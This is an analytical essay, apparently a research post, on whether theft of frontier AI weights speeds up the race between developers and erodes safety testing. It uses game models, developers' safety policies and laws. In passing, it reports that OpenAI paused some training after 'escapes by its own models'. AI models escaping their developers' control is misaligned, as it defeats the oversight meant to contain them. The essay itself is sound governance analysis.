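The assumption that China steals only one model is also doubtful. One of the scenario's authors later called the choice between one theft and several a toss-up. They settled on one because the United States could quickly make another theft slower and harder, while China, only two or three months behind, would gain less from it. OpenBrain does this mainly by closing fast internet connections to its data centres, so that copying the much larger Agent-3 would take more than three months. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which sets out the scenario's security assumptions, has OpenBrain reach the highest level of protection only in December 2027.

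A reviewer who commented on the scenario before publication thought China would probably have stolen a full set of weights again. He had become less confident in limits on outgoing data because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and because distillation might shrink what a thief needs to take. If he is right, the victim would lose its lead again shortly before the vote on Agent-4. But a copy that takes three months to transfer is already three months old when the thief gets it, so slow thefts become less worthwhile as the victim progresses faster.

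### Theft in race simulation games

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which teams act as the US and Chinese governments and as technology companies racing to build AI that would transform society. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reflect on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events.

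In the games, late thefts often occurred when one bloc was better at AI and the other was better at hacking. These thefts changed the race immediately and often destabilised it. Some led to further cyberattacks or military action, while others led to negotiations. Sometimes neither side responded, and both went on to deploy their systems. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A simple loop in which both sides keep cutting their tests doesn't account for all these outcomes.

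Players also neglected safety, even though many knew a lot about AI risks. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously while cutting corners themselves near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team delayed because of safety concerns.

That record is bleak, but it is weak evidence about the effects of theft. If no team delayed in any game, a theft can't have made teams less willing to delay. The race alone was enough to keep them from delaying, or perhaps the format was, since players in the last turn have no later turns to protect. The rules also encouraged hacking by scoring every team on "cyber power".

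The game's rules probably overstate one danger of a theft. Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls separately to see whether its AI is safe, and the game ends badly if any roll fails. If two teams' AIs each have a 70% chance of being safe, both will be safe only 49% of the time. After a theft, though, the two teams would have copies of the same model, which would tend to fail together, so the chance that both are safe would be between 49% and 70%.

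Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions, and then drew the lessons. They had filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. A better test would run the same game many times, allow theft in only half the sessions, and give teams enough turns after a theft to change their safety work more than once.

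## When a theft would not speed up the race

A theft doesn't have to make either side less careful. A rival that catches up may no longer need to take risks with technology it barely understands, and a developer that expects its next model to be stolen too may see little point in building it faster. These arguments come from formal models and opinion pieces, and no real theft has tested them.

### A rival that no longer needs to gamble

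In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage from a new technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each knows the other's level. In each period, a state can wait or try to use the technology. If it tries, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2 up, a weaker version that it understands better and can use more safely. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or do neither. After each period, each state has some chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology without risk, so it wins.

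The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 after a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The results depend on how hostile the states are to each other and how capable the trailing state is. According to the published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile trailing state doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. A very hostile one that is fairly close behind gambles by cutting corners, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are far behind give up, and those who are level have a fair chance without cheating. Those who are a little behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

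The table shows what this could mean for a theft that lets a rival one level behind catch up with the leader. It applies the model's rules to settings taken mostly from one of the paper's charts. An attempt has an 11% chance of disaster if a state uses the most powerful version it can build, and a 1% chance if it uses a version it understands better. The laggard's version has a 3% chance of winning. The leader can use an equally powerful version that has a 13% chance of winning because it makes fewer mistakes. Each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level.

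| Enmity (*e*) | Chance of eventual disaster with the rival behind | Chance of eventual disaster after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, the leader waits while it is ahead, but both states start using the technology once they are level, so the theft doubles the risk. At 0.5, the theft makes almost no difference. At 0.9, it removes most of the risk, because the laggard would otherwise have gambled.

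A laggard may gamble on a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster because it also expects to lose something each time the leader makes an attempt. At an enmity of 0.9, that expected loss is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.13, or about 0.13, which is more than the 0.11 that the laggard risks with its own attempt. By trying first, the laggard may end the race before the leader can win. At an enmity of 0.5, its expected loss from the leader's attempt is only 0.075, so the laggard prefers to wait.

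A partial theft could be worse than a complete one. If the laggard's version had a 1% chance of winning instead of 3%, and the leader's equally powerful version had an 11% chance instead of 13%, the laggard would wait even at an enmity of 0.9, and the risk would be about 8%. A theft that slightly improved the laggard's chances but left it behind could therefore raise the risk from 8% to 41%. Stafford and colleagues warn of this in discussing a world where great powers can't keep secrets from each other. Distillation might have this effect, since it gives a rival only part of a model's ability.

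The calming effect of a theft depends on whether the thief gains understanding as well as power. In the model of the race, a state that catches up is safer because it knows more about the technology. A thief that takes only the weights gains the power without the victim's understanding, a more dangerous combination than any the model of the race allows. The argument that theft could calm the race works best for a thief that already builds good AI models or also steals the victim's safety research.

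Enmity is hard to measure, but there are some signs that it may be lower. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in November that the two had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could threaten human survival. Leaders who fear a disaster more should be less bothered, by comparison, about losing the race, which means lower enmity. But China's record of the meeting gives little detail, and the journal didn't call for slowing down.

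The behaviour of followers would be better evidence. If Chinese developers tested their models more thoroughly as they closed the gap, that would suggest they had taken more risks when they were further behind. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models but lacked guardrails against hacking. That doesn't fit the pattern, though one model isn't enough to settle the question.

### When speed buys no lead

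If a rival can steal whatever the victim builds next, building it sooner only gives the rival a better model sooner. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, concludes that the United States shouldn't let its developers advance the frontier until they are secure against state hackers. Harjas points out that the security startup Hacktron took over two employee accounts at OpenAI in July. Copying a model's weights would take more than that, but a state could use far more resources. Harjas is most worried about the theft of an AI that does research better than people, because it would leave American companies with no lead they could give up to work on safety.

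Harjas is arguing against the popular position, described in War on the Rocks (2025), that light regulation should help the United States innovate faster while export controls slow China down. That works only if China can't take the results. *Winning arms races* objects more broadly that rivals could borrow, steal or imitate the first AGI within a year or two, and asks supporters of a race what they plan to do then.

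Economists make a similar argument about research in general. A firm has less reason to invest in an invention if competitors can copy it cheaply, which is the usual argument for patents. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* applies this to AI by imagining a world in which anyone can easily steal any trained model. Nobody would then gain money or military advantage from training one, so AGI would arrive only if someone paid for it as philanthropy.

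Most real situations would be less extreme. Suppose a new model would stay ahead for eight months if nobody stole it. If thefts happen at random, once a year on average, the victim can expect 5.8 months of exclusive use. That falls to 2.8 months if thefts average one every three months, and to one month if they average one a month. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that theft has to be frequent before speed becomes nearly worthless.

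Frequent theft wouldn't necessarily protect testing, because a thief can take a model while its developer is still testing it. If thefts happen every three months on average, the chance of one during a two-month testing programme is 49%. A developer facing that risk might spend less on building its next model but use it as soon as possible, before somebody steals it. Stafford and colleagues expect something similar in a world without secrets, where anyone with a temporary advantage has a reason to take more risks to exploit it.

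The victim may also have reasons to hurry that don't depend on the thief. An American company competes with other American companies, and a theft by China doesn't reduce its lead over them. The victim may also have far more chips than the thief. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. If each side used all its chips to run the same model, the United States could run about ten times as many copies.

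Developers' behaviour so far suggests that these reasons matter. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that frontier AI research was vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China, but companies kept investing heavily in new models. Their managers may not have expected a theft, or may have thought a new model would pay off anyway. Either way, the argument is a better guide to what a government might want than to what a company would choose by itself.

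### Securing the laboratory first

Waiting for better security could take a long time. *Implications of the AI security gap* judged that frontier companies were at least several years away from even a minimal version of level five, the highest on RAND's scale. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure* doubted that any of them was on track to stop states from stealing weights by 2027. It also expected companies to abandon some of their plans, because strong security is expensive.

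A developer that stopped for three years to improve its security, so that a theft could not erase its lead, might lose that lead without any theft, since the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up. The case for waiting is therefore strongest if the rival would stall without stolen or distilled technology.

Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* argues that the theft of an old model such as GPT-4 hardly matters and that the weights to protect are those of AGI. By the same reasoning, a government could let developers build ordinary models but require much stronger security before they train one that could automate AI research.

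Better security might also bring back the pressure to race. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* explains that secure weights make winning more valuable, because the winner keeps its lead, and make losing worse, because the loser can't catch up by stealing. In the illustration above, security that reduced thefts from once a month to once a year would raise the expected lead from one month to 5.8 months. The post presents this as a possible side effect and doesn't argue against better security. The effect on safety depends on what the victim does with its protected lead. Harjas wants developers to use it for careful work, but a company could also use it to pull further ahead.

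Where a developer moves its people and chips after a breach would show whether the theft had sped up the race. Anthropic's response to distillation is a partial comparison. It knew that copiers would quickly go after each new model, and it invested in better defences but kept releasing models. OpenAI came closer to securing its laboratory before continuing development when it apparently interrupted some frontier training in 2026, but it was reacting to escapes by its own models, not to a theft.

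### If every developer shared its findings

In Gan's model of competing laboratories, developers would voluntarily slow down if they all shared their discoveries immediately. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. The part that goes to capability research is its research share. A larger research share brings very powerful AI sooner and improves the developer's odds of winning the main commercial prize. But a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them stood to gain.

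A developer accepts an extra month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For a developer in a race, it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly discount rate (the cost of getting profits a month later), *κ* is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the whole industry stands to gain. With three developers, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or 8.25% a month.

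If a common rule set the same research share for all three developers, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. A developer that slows down alone gives up some of its chance at the prize and bears the full loss from its own delay, yet it reduces the danger from only one of the three laboratories. When all three slow down together, their chances stay the same and the danger from every laboratory falls.

In Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research. They get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's example. Under the best common rule, the research share falls to 0.06%, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 6%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would still reduce it to about 4%.

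If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and moving faster no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each developer's research also advances the others and adds to the danger everywhere, so the developer takes all of that danger into account. The hurdle falls to 0.25%, and the developers choose the slow pace without a rule requiring it.

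### How theft differs from sharing

A theft transfers research only from the victim to the thief. This calculation extends Gan's numbers to theft. Suppose three developers are level, and any rival that copies the victim immediately gets everything the victim discovers. If one rival does so, extra speed helps the victim only against the other, which halves the reward from the prize. The victim's research also adds to the danger at two laboratories instead of one.

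| Who copies the victim | Share of the industry's danger the victim's research affects | Victim's gain from arriving a month earlier | Victim's hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | One third | 2.75% | 8.25% |
| One rival | Two thirds | 1.5% | 2.25% |
| Both rivals | All | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Even theft by one rival would greatly weaken the victim's reason to hurry. But the thief would have the same reason to race as before. Its hurdle would still be 8.25%, because it keeps its own discoveries private and can use them to get ahead of the victim. The victim would be slowing down mostly alone, which in Gan's model achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

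Theft also takes time, and a thief may need months to get into a developer's network, copy a model and start running it. Gan notes that developers still compete to some extent when they publish late, because the one that made the discovery has a head start. With his numbers, a four-month head start would give the victim of a theft a 57% chance of winning against a single rival, compared with 50% if they were level.

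Secrecy matters more, because the victim slows down only if it knows that its discoveries are leaking. If it doesn't notice the theft, its hurdle stays at 8.25% and it races as before, while the thief benefits from the victim's work. A thief with only the weights also lacks the methods that Gan's developers would share, so it may struggle to continue from where the victim stopped.

The victim would therefore slow down most if it knew that its main competitors were quickly and repeatedly stealing everything from it. Such a victim would also have the strongest reason to improve its security, and if it succeeded, it would again benefit from moving fast.

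The result also depends on why developers hurry. Because Gan chose the value of a head start to fit an assumed speed, his model can't show that developers hurry to get one. A government that wants powerful AI as soon as possible would have little reason to slow down if a rival had a copy. Delay must also make AI safer for the result to hold. If developers learned nothing about safety from the extra months, waiting would only prolong the danger, and in the model neither sharing nor a common rule would slow them down.

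The best test would compare developers' research shares before and after important discoveries became public, but companies don't routinely publish these figures. DeepSeek's release of R1, which anyone could download, is a rough substitute. Afterwards, OpenAI promised earlier releases, the opposite of what we would expect if developers shared all their findings. But OpenAI's own findings were private, so it could still hope to get ahead.

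## Promises one side can make alone

A victim could try to protect its safety margin by promising to keep it whatever a rival does. Such a promise could also weaken the loop in which each side's cuts prompt the other to cut more. In the earlier worked example, each side ends up cutting eight weeks of testing, but if the victim cuts nothing, the thief cuts only four. No developer is publicly known to have had to keep such a promise after a theft of frontier weights, so the evidence comes from developers' written policies, what happened to one earlier promise, laws and Gan's model.

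### What makes a promise binding

A promise binds a developer if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it, even when the temptation to break it is greatest. A theft can stop a promise from binding by making it more rewarding to break. Suppose two developers are competing for a main commercial prize worth $100 billion, and one has promised three months of testing that it could skip. By Gan's odds, if that developer is a year ahead, skipping the tests raises its chance of winning by 4.4 percentage points, which is worth $4.4 billion. If a theft has left the two developers level, skipping them is worth $5.6 billion.

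If outsiders would discover the cut only half the time, the penalty has to be at least twice the gain, or $8.8 billion before the theft and $11.2 billion after it. A penalty of $10 billion would therefore be enough to hold the developer to its promise before the theft but not after it.

The penalty for breaking a voluntary promise may also shrink just when the developer most needs a reason to keep it. That penalty is mainly the lost trust of customers, employees and officials, who may forgive a company that says it has to keep up with a thief.

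### How developers' policies treat rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies for handling their models' most dangerous abilities, and each policy has a clause that takes account of less careful rivals. None of these clauses mentions a stolen copy of the developer's own model, so how they would apply to one is a matter of interpretation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a conditional commitment to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

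If such a model were stolen, the commitment would probably end as soon as Anthropic found out. An undetected theft would leave the commitment in force, because its condition depends on what Anthropic believes. A theft would also make it much harder to argue that risk is contained, because that argument has to cover harm from stolen weights. Anthropic could therefore lose its safety case and be released from its commitment to wait for one at the same time.

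A second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic would then match their precautions, and delay until it could do so. A thief that hides its copy can't show that its risks are contained, so a single known thief could stop this commitment from applying.

If Anthropic went ahead largely because rivals had already made the world dangerous, it would still need explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It would also have to publish an analysis comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when no commitment requires it.

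OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another frontier developer develops or releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

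These conditions make the clause hard to use against a secret copy. OpenAI might be unable to confirm what the thief was doing, and a public statement could reveal how it had found out. The clause may not even apply if the thief is an intelligence service, which isn't obviously a "frontier AI developer". The conditions would be easier to meet if the thief sold access openly. OpenAI could very easily stay more careful than a thief that had removed every safeguard. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met, and the theft would already have raised the baseline risk.

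Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) lets the company consider what other "publicly available models" can do when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A stolen model would be publicly available if the thief leaked it or sold access to it, but not if the thief kept it secret.

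Google DeepMind can also accept its own security as adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. Read literally, this creates a loophole after a leak, because the company could compare its security with that of the leaked copy of its own model, which would be unprotected on the internet. The company would probably not read the clause that way, but it would make that decision itself. A review of the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

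The table gives the most natural reading of each clause.

| Developer | What allows a lower standard | If the thief keeps the copy secret | If the thief offers it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It no longer believes it has a significant lead | Applies once Anthropic learns of the theft | Applies |
| OpenAI | It confirms that another frontier developer has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies, if the other conditions hold |
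| Google DeepMind | Similar public models have few safeguards | Doesn't apply | Applies |

### Anthropic's reversal and its later delay

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

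Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The argument has some force, because a developer that stops also loses some of its ability to do safety research on the newest models and to influence everyone else.

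Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. This weakens the hope that a promise will survive a theft, because a developer that sees a strong temptation coming can rewrite the promise first. Rewriting can also be quick, since Anthropic's board can approve a change after consulting the trust, and the company needs to publish the new version only by the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, although most of the later changes were small and one gave the trust the power to request outside reviews.

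Anthropic did lose trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a question of whether the company had broken its promise. Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about what it had promised. One thought it would be strange to read a promise to delay "if needed" as having an unstated exception for when rivals don't delay. Vague wording like this makes a promise easier to break, because the developer can deny having made it.

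Customers who objected also had few better alternatives. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some of the companies had cited their competitors' behaviour. A company loses little by weakening or dropping its pledge when most of the industry does the same.

Anthropic was still free to pause, and in November it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

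In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and could use some of what it learned to catch up with its schedule. The estimate covers only timing, so six weeks of better security could still be worthwhile.

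Anthropic's decision to delay didn't oblige it to wait again after a theft. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### One developer's restraint and a common rule

Even a promise that is kept may achieve little if no other developer makes it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates what happens when only one of three developers limits its research share, the part of its computing power that goes to making models more capable. Without any limit, all three have a research share of 50%, and the illustrative risk of catastrophe is 75%. The 0.06% in the table is the best common rule.

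| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one developer holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

When only one of the three developers restrains itself, the benefit is 27–30% of what it would be if all three followed the same rule. Its restraint removes most of the danger from its own laboratory, but the other two keep racing, though slightly more slowly.

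A voluntary pledge by all three to use the 0.06% share wouldn't last either, because each developer would still gain by speeding up again.

Whether rivals also slow down depends on how large the prize for winning is assumed to be. In the model, each developer keeps some basic value if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner also gets the prize. With three developers, if one slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is more than three times the basic value, and speed up when it is less. In Gan's main example, the prize is exactly three times the basic value. A victim that slowed down slightly could therefore make its rivals either more or less careful, and nobody has measured which.

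Gan also assumes that the three developers start level, have the same computing power, contribute equally to the danger and each choose one research share for the whole period. A victim and thief might start level after a theft. But if the thief had far fewer chips, it would probably advance more slowly, and the victim's restraint might then reduce the danger by more than these figures.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord has four layers:

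- controls inside each company that monitor models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that oversees the rest

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month.

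In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by making developers do more safety work. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. Some of the benefit would be lost because developers would respond to the greater safety by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Adding a common rule on speed would cut the risk to about 4%.

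The model doesn't cover how well auditors do their job. A good auditor might make it harder for a victim to hide that it had shortened its tests. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish what auditors find, and a foreign thief hasn't signed it.

### Laws that would still apply after a theft

A company can rewrite its own policy but not a law. A law that applies to all developers in a market also prevents a victim's domestic competitors from gaining by testing less, although it doesn't stop a thief abroad from doing so.

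Four laws are the most relevant:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has similar requirements, a 72-hour limit for reporting and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
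- Illinois' SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
- The EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month.

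None of these laws sets a minimum number of weeks for testing. They mainly make developers explain and document what they do, and much of the content comes from the companies. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

A law that enforces developers' own safety frameworks can also give legal force to the frameworks' clauses about rivals. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, makes a large developer liable for failing to follow its own published framework. If that framework allows lower standards when a rival is careless, a developer whose model was stolen could use the exception and still comply. It could also change the framework, provided it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders would at least know that something had changed.

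The fines are small compared with the gain from skipping tests. In the earlier illustration, skipping three months of tests was worth $5.6 billion to a victim that had lost its lead. A $1 million fine is less than a five-thousandth of that. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is still too little on its own to outweigh the gain. Losing access to the European market could cost much more.

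The EU AI Act and SB 53 have other gaps. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could move some of a victim's work outside the Act's scope by taking it over. SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect national security. It also counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so a victim might not have to report other thefts as critical safety incidents.

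Laws that focus on released models may also miss what a victim does internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's rules, covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal use only in some cases. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the EU law's research exemption covers developers' internal testing. A victim could therefore use an undertested model to speed up its own research while following every rule on public releases.

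The US government has already loosened one proposed check on AI for fear of losing its lead. In May 2026, Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine advanced models before release. The order he signed in June asks for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and participation is voluntary. A theft would increase the fear of losing the lead. State and EU laws take longer to change than a presidential order, so they are more likely to last through the first months after a theft.

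### What a thief could promise

A thief that denies the theft can't promise to test the stolen model without confessing. But it could make a general promise that covers the model without mentioning it. For example, a company might promise to spend three months testing every model above a certain level of capability, wherever the model came from. There is no record of a thief doing this, so what follows is reasoning from incentives.

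Outsiders can check such a promise only for models they know about. If the thief runs its copy in secret, it can break the promise without penalty, so the victim has no reason to believe the thief. The promise is more credible for a model the thief sells to the public, since customers and researchers can at least see whether it has safeguards.

The thief could let independent evaluators examine its models, but the evaluators might recognise the stolen one from its answers, perhaps even after retraining. An honest developer doesn't face this risk, so refusing access is evidence of theft, though only slight evidence, because honest developers also refuse access to protect their secrets.

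A thief might find it easier to show restraint than to promise it. It could avoid using the model for conspicuous hacking and add strong safeguards before any public release. The victim might notice that the attacks it feared hadn't happened and feel less pressure to hurry. But the victim couldn't tell a careful thief from one that was using the model quietly, or from a rival that had stolen nothing.

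Thieves also differ in what they have to lose. A company with foreign customers would suffer if it were caught breaking a promise, and a state might face sanctions. A criminal group has no reputation for safety to protect, so its promises would have almost no credibility.

### Commitments made before a theft

The best time for a developer to bind itself is while it still has a lead, when the promise requires less sacrifice and nobody is in a hurry. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the rule that stops trading on a stock exchange when prices move too fast. The exchange set the limit "when everyone was calm", so nobody has to decide during a panic.

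They want every developer to state publicly who can stop a model's training or release, what would trigger that decision, and whether it would hold if competitors continued. The last question matters most after a theft. They also want evidence that the process for stopping works, either from actual use or from a test that outsiders observed.

Another of their proposals is for developers to publish two "clocks", the time they take to build AI systems and the time they take to check them. One developer could do this alone, without slowing down or revealing how its models work. If a victim's checking time then fell from eight weeks to two, outsiders would know. In the opening illustration, raising the chance of discovery from 50% to 90% would reduce the penalty needed after a theft from $11.2 billion to $6.2 billion, so the $10 billion penalty would again be large enough.

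A promise to test for a minimum time carries no penalty by itself if the developer breaks it. Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as a first step, followed by contracts that let an outsider stop a release, and eventually by law. A contract that fixes a minimum testing time would be harder to escape than a company policy, as long as the outsider could refuse to waive it. The minimum would have to be long enough to matter but short enough that the developer wouldn't rather break the contract.

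A developer should also promise only what it could deliver after a theft. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how far development falls behind its full-speed schedule. In his scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and the rival's catch-up time allows 12 months of delay, so development can take up to 30 months. The safety research needed to stay under the cap takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to it. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

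A theft could reduce the allowable delay to almost nothing. Extending Gan's numbers to that case gives the developer 18 months in total and requires safety research to be at least 96% as productive as he assumes. Even at 96%, almost no computing power would be left for development. In practice, the developer would have to give up one of its promises, and if its commitment doesn't specify which one, it would have to choose in a hurry after the theft.

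Doing safety research early would avoid part of this problem. Gan studies a policy in which a developer first puts all its computing power into safety and then follows its original development path. The developer's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts down that path a year late, it can keep to the original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. If the model is stolen after the safety work is finished, the victim can no longer save time by skipping that work. The policy doesn't help with tests that need a finished model, which are among the easiest for a hurried victim to cut.

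Promises about security are probably easier to keep than promises about testing time. After a theft, longer testing helps the rival catch up, but better security protects whatever lead the victim can rebuild. The theft therefore gives the victim a new reason to keep a promise to reach a certain level of security before developing the next model, even as it tempts the victim to break that promise. The victim still loses time if the security work delays development.

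AI companies' existing policies only partly commit them to strong security. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels before AI can automate research, but it doesn't promise to reach that level alone. OpenAI requires extra security during the development of models that reach its "critical" threshold. Google DeepMind makes further development of its most dangerous models depend on a recommended level of security, unless it judges its existing security adequate.

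Developers can also narrow a security promise before anyone tests it. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its security standard for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that these models were more likely to cause harm through misuse by many customers than through theft. That may have been right for those models, but a state that wants a frontier model's weights could well begin by recruiting one of the developer's employees.

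## What the two sides could agree on

An agreement would restrain both sides, whereas a promise by one side to be careful leaves the other free to hurry. The case for an agreement rests mainly on two formal models that economists published in the autumn of 2026. Neither includes a theft, and no government or developer is publicly known to have negotiated with a rival over a stolen frontier AI model.

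### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking developers would slow down without a government making them. In their game, each developer chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold marks how much capability existing safety knowledge can handle, and it rises at a steady speed *g*, slower than a racing developer's capability. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable developer stays at or below the threshold. If that developer goes above it, both face a risk that can grow as its capability moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both.

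Until then, a developer's profits grow at rate *α* if it races while its rival pauses, and shrink at rate *β* if it pauses while its rival races. If both race, profits grow at rate *α* − *β*, which is positive.

If both developers are exactly at the threshold and slow down together from full speed to *g*, each gives up (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) of profit growth and neither runs any risk. A developer that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress still reduces its profits. These two losses are the boundaries between three regions. The effective disaster rate *h* measures danger by condensing the changing risk of a race that starts at the threshold into one constant rate. In an equilibrium, neither developer can gain by changing only its own plan.

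| Effective disaster rate | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
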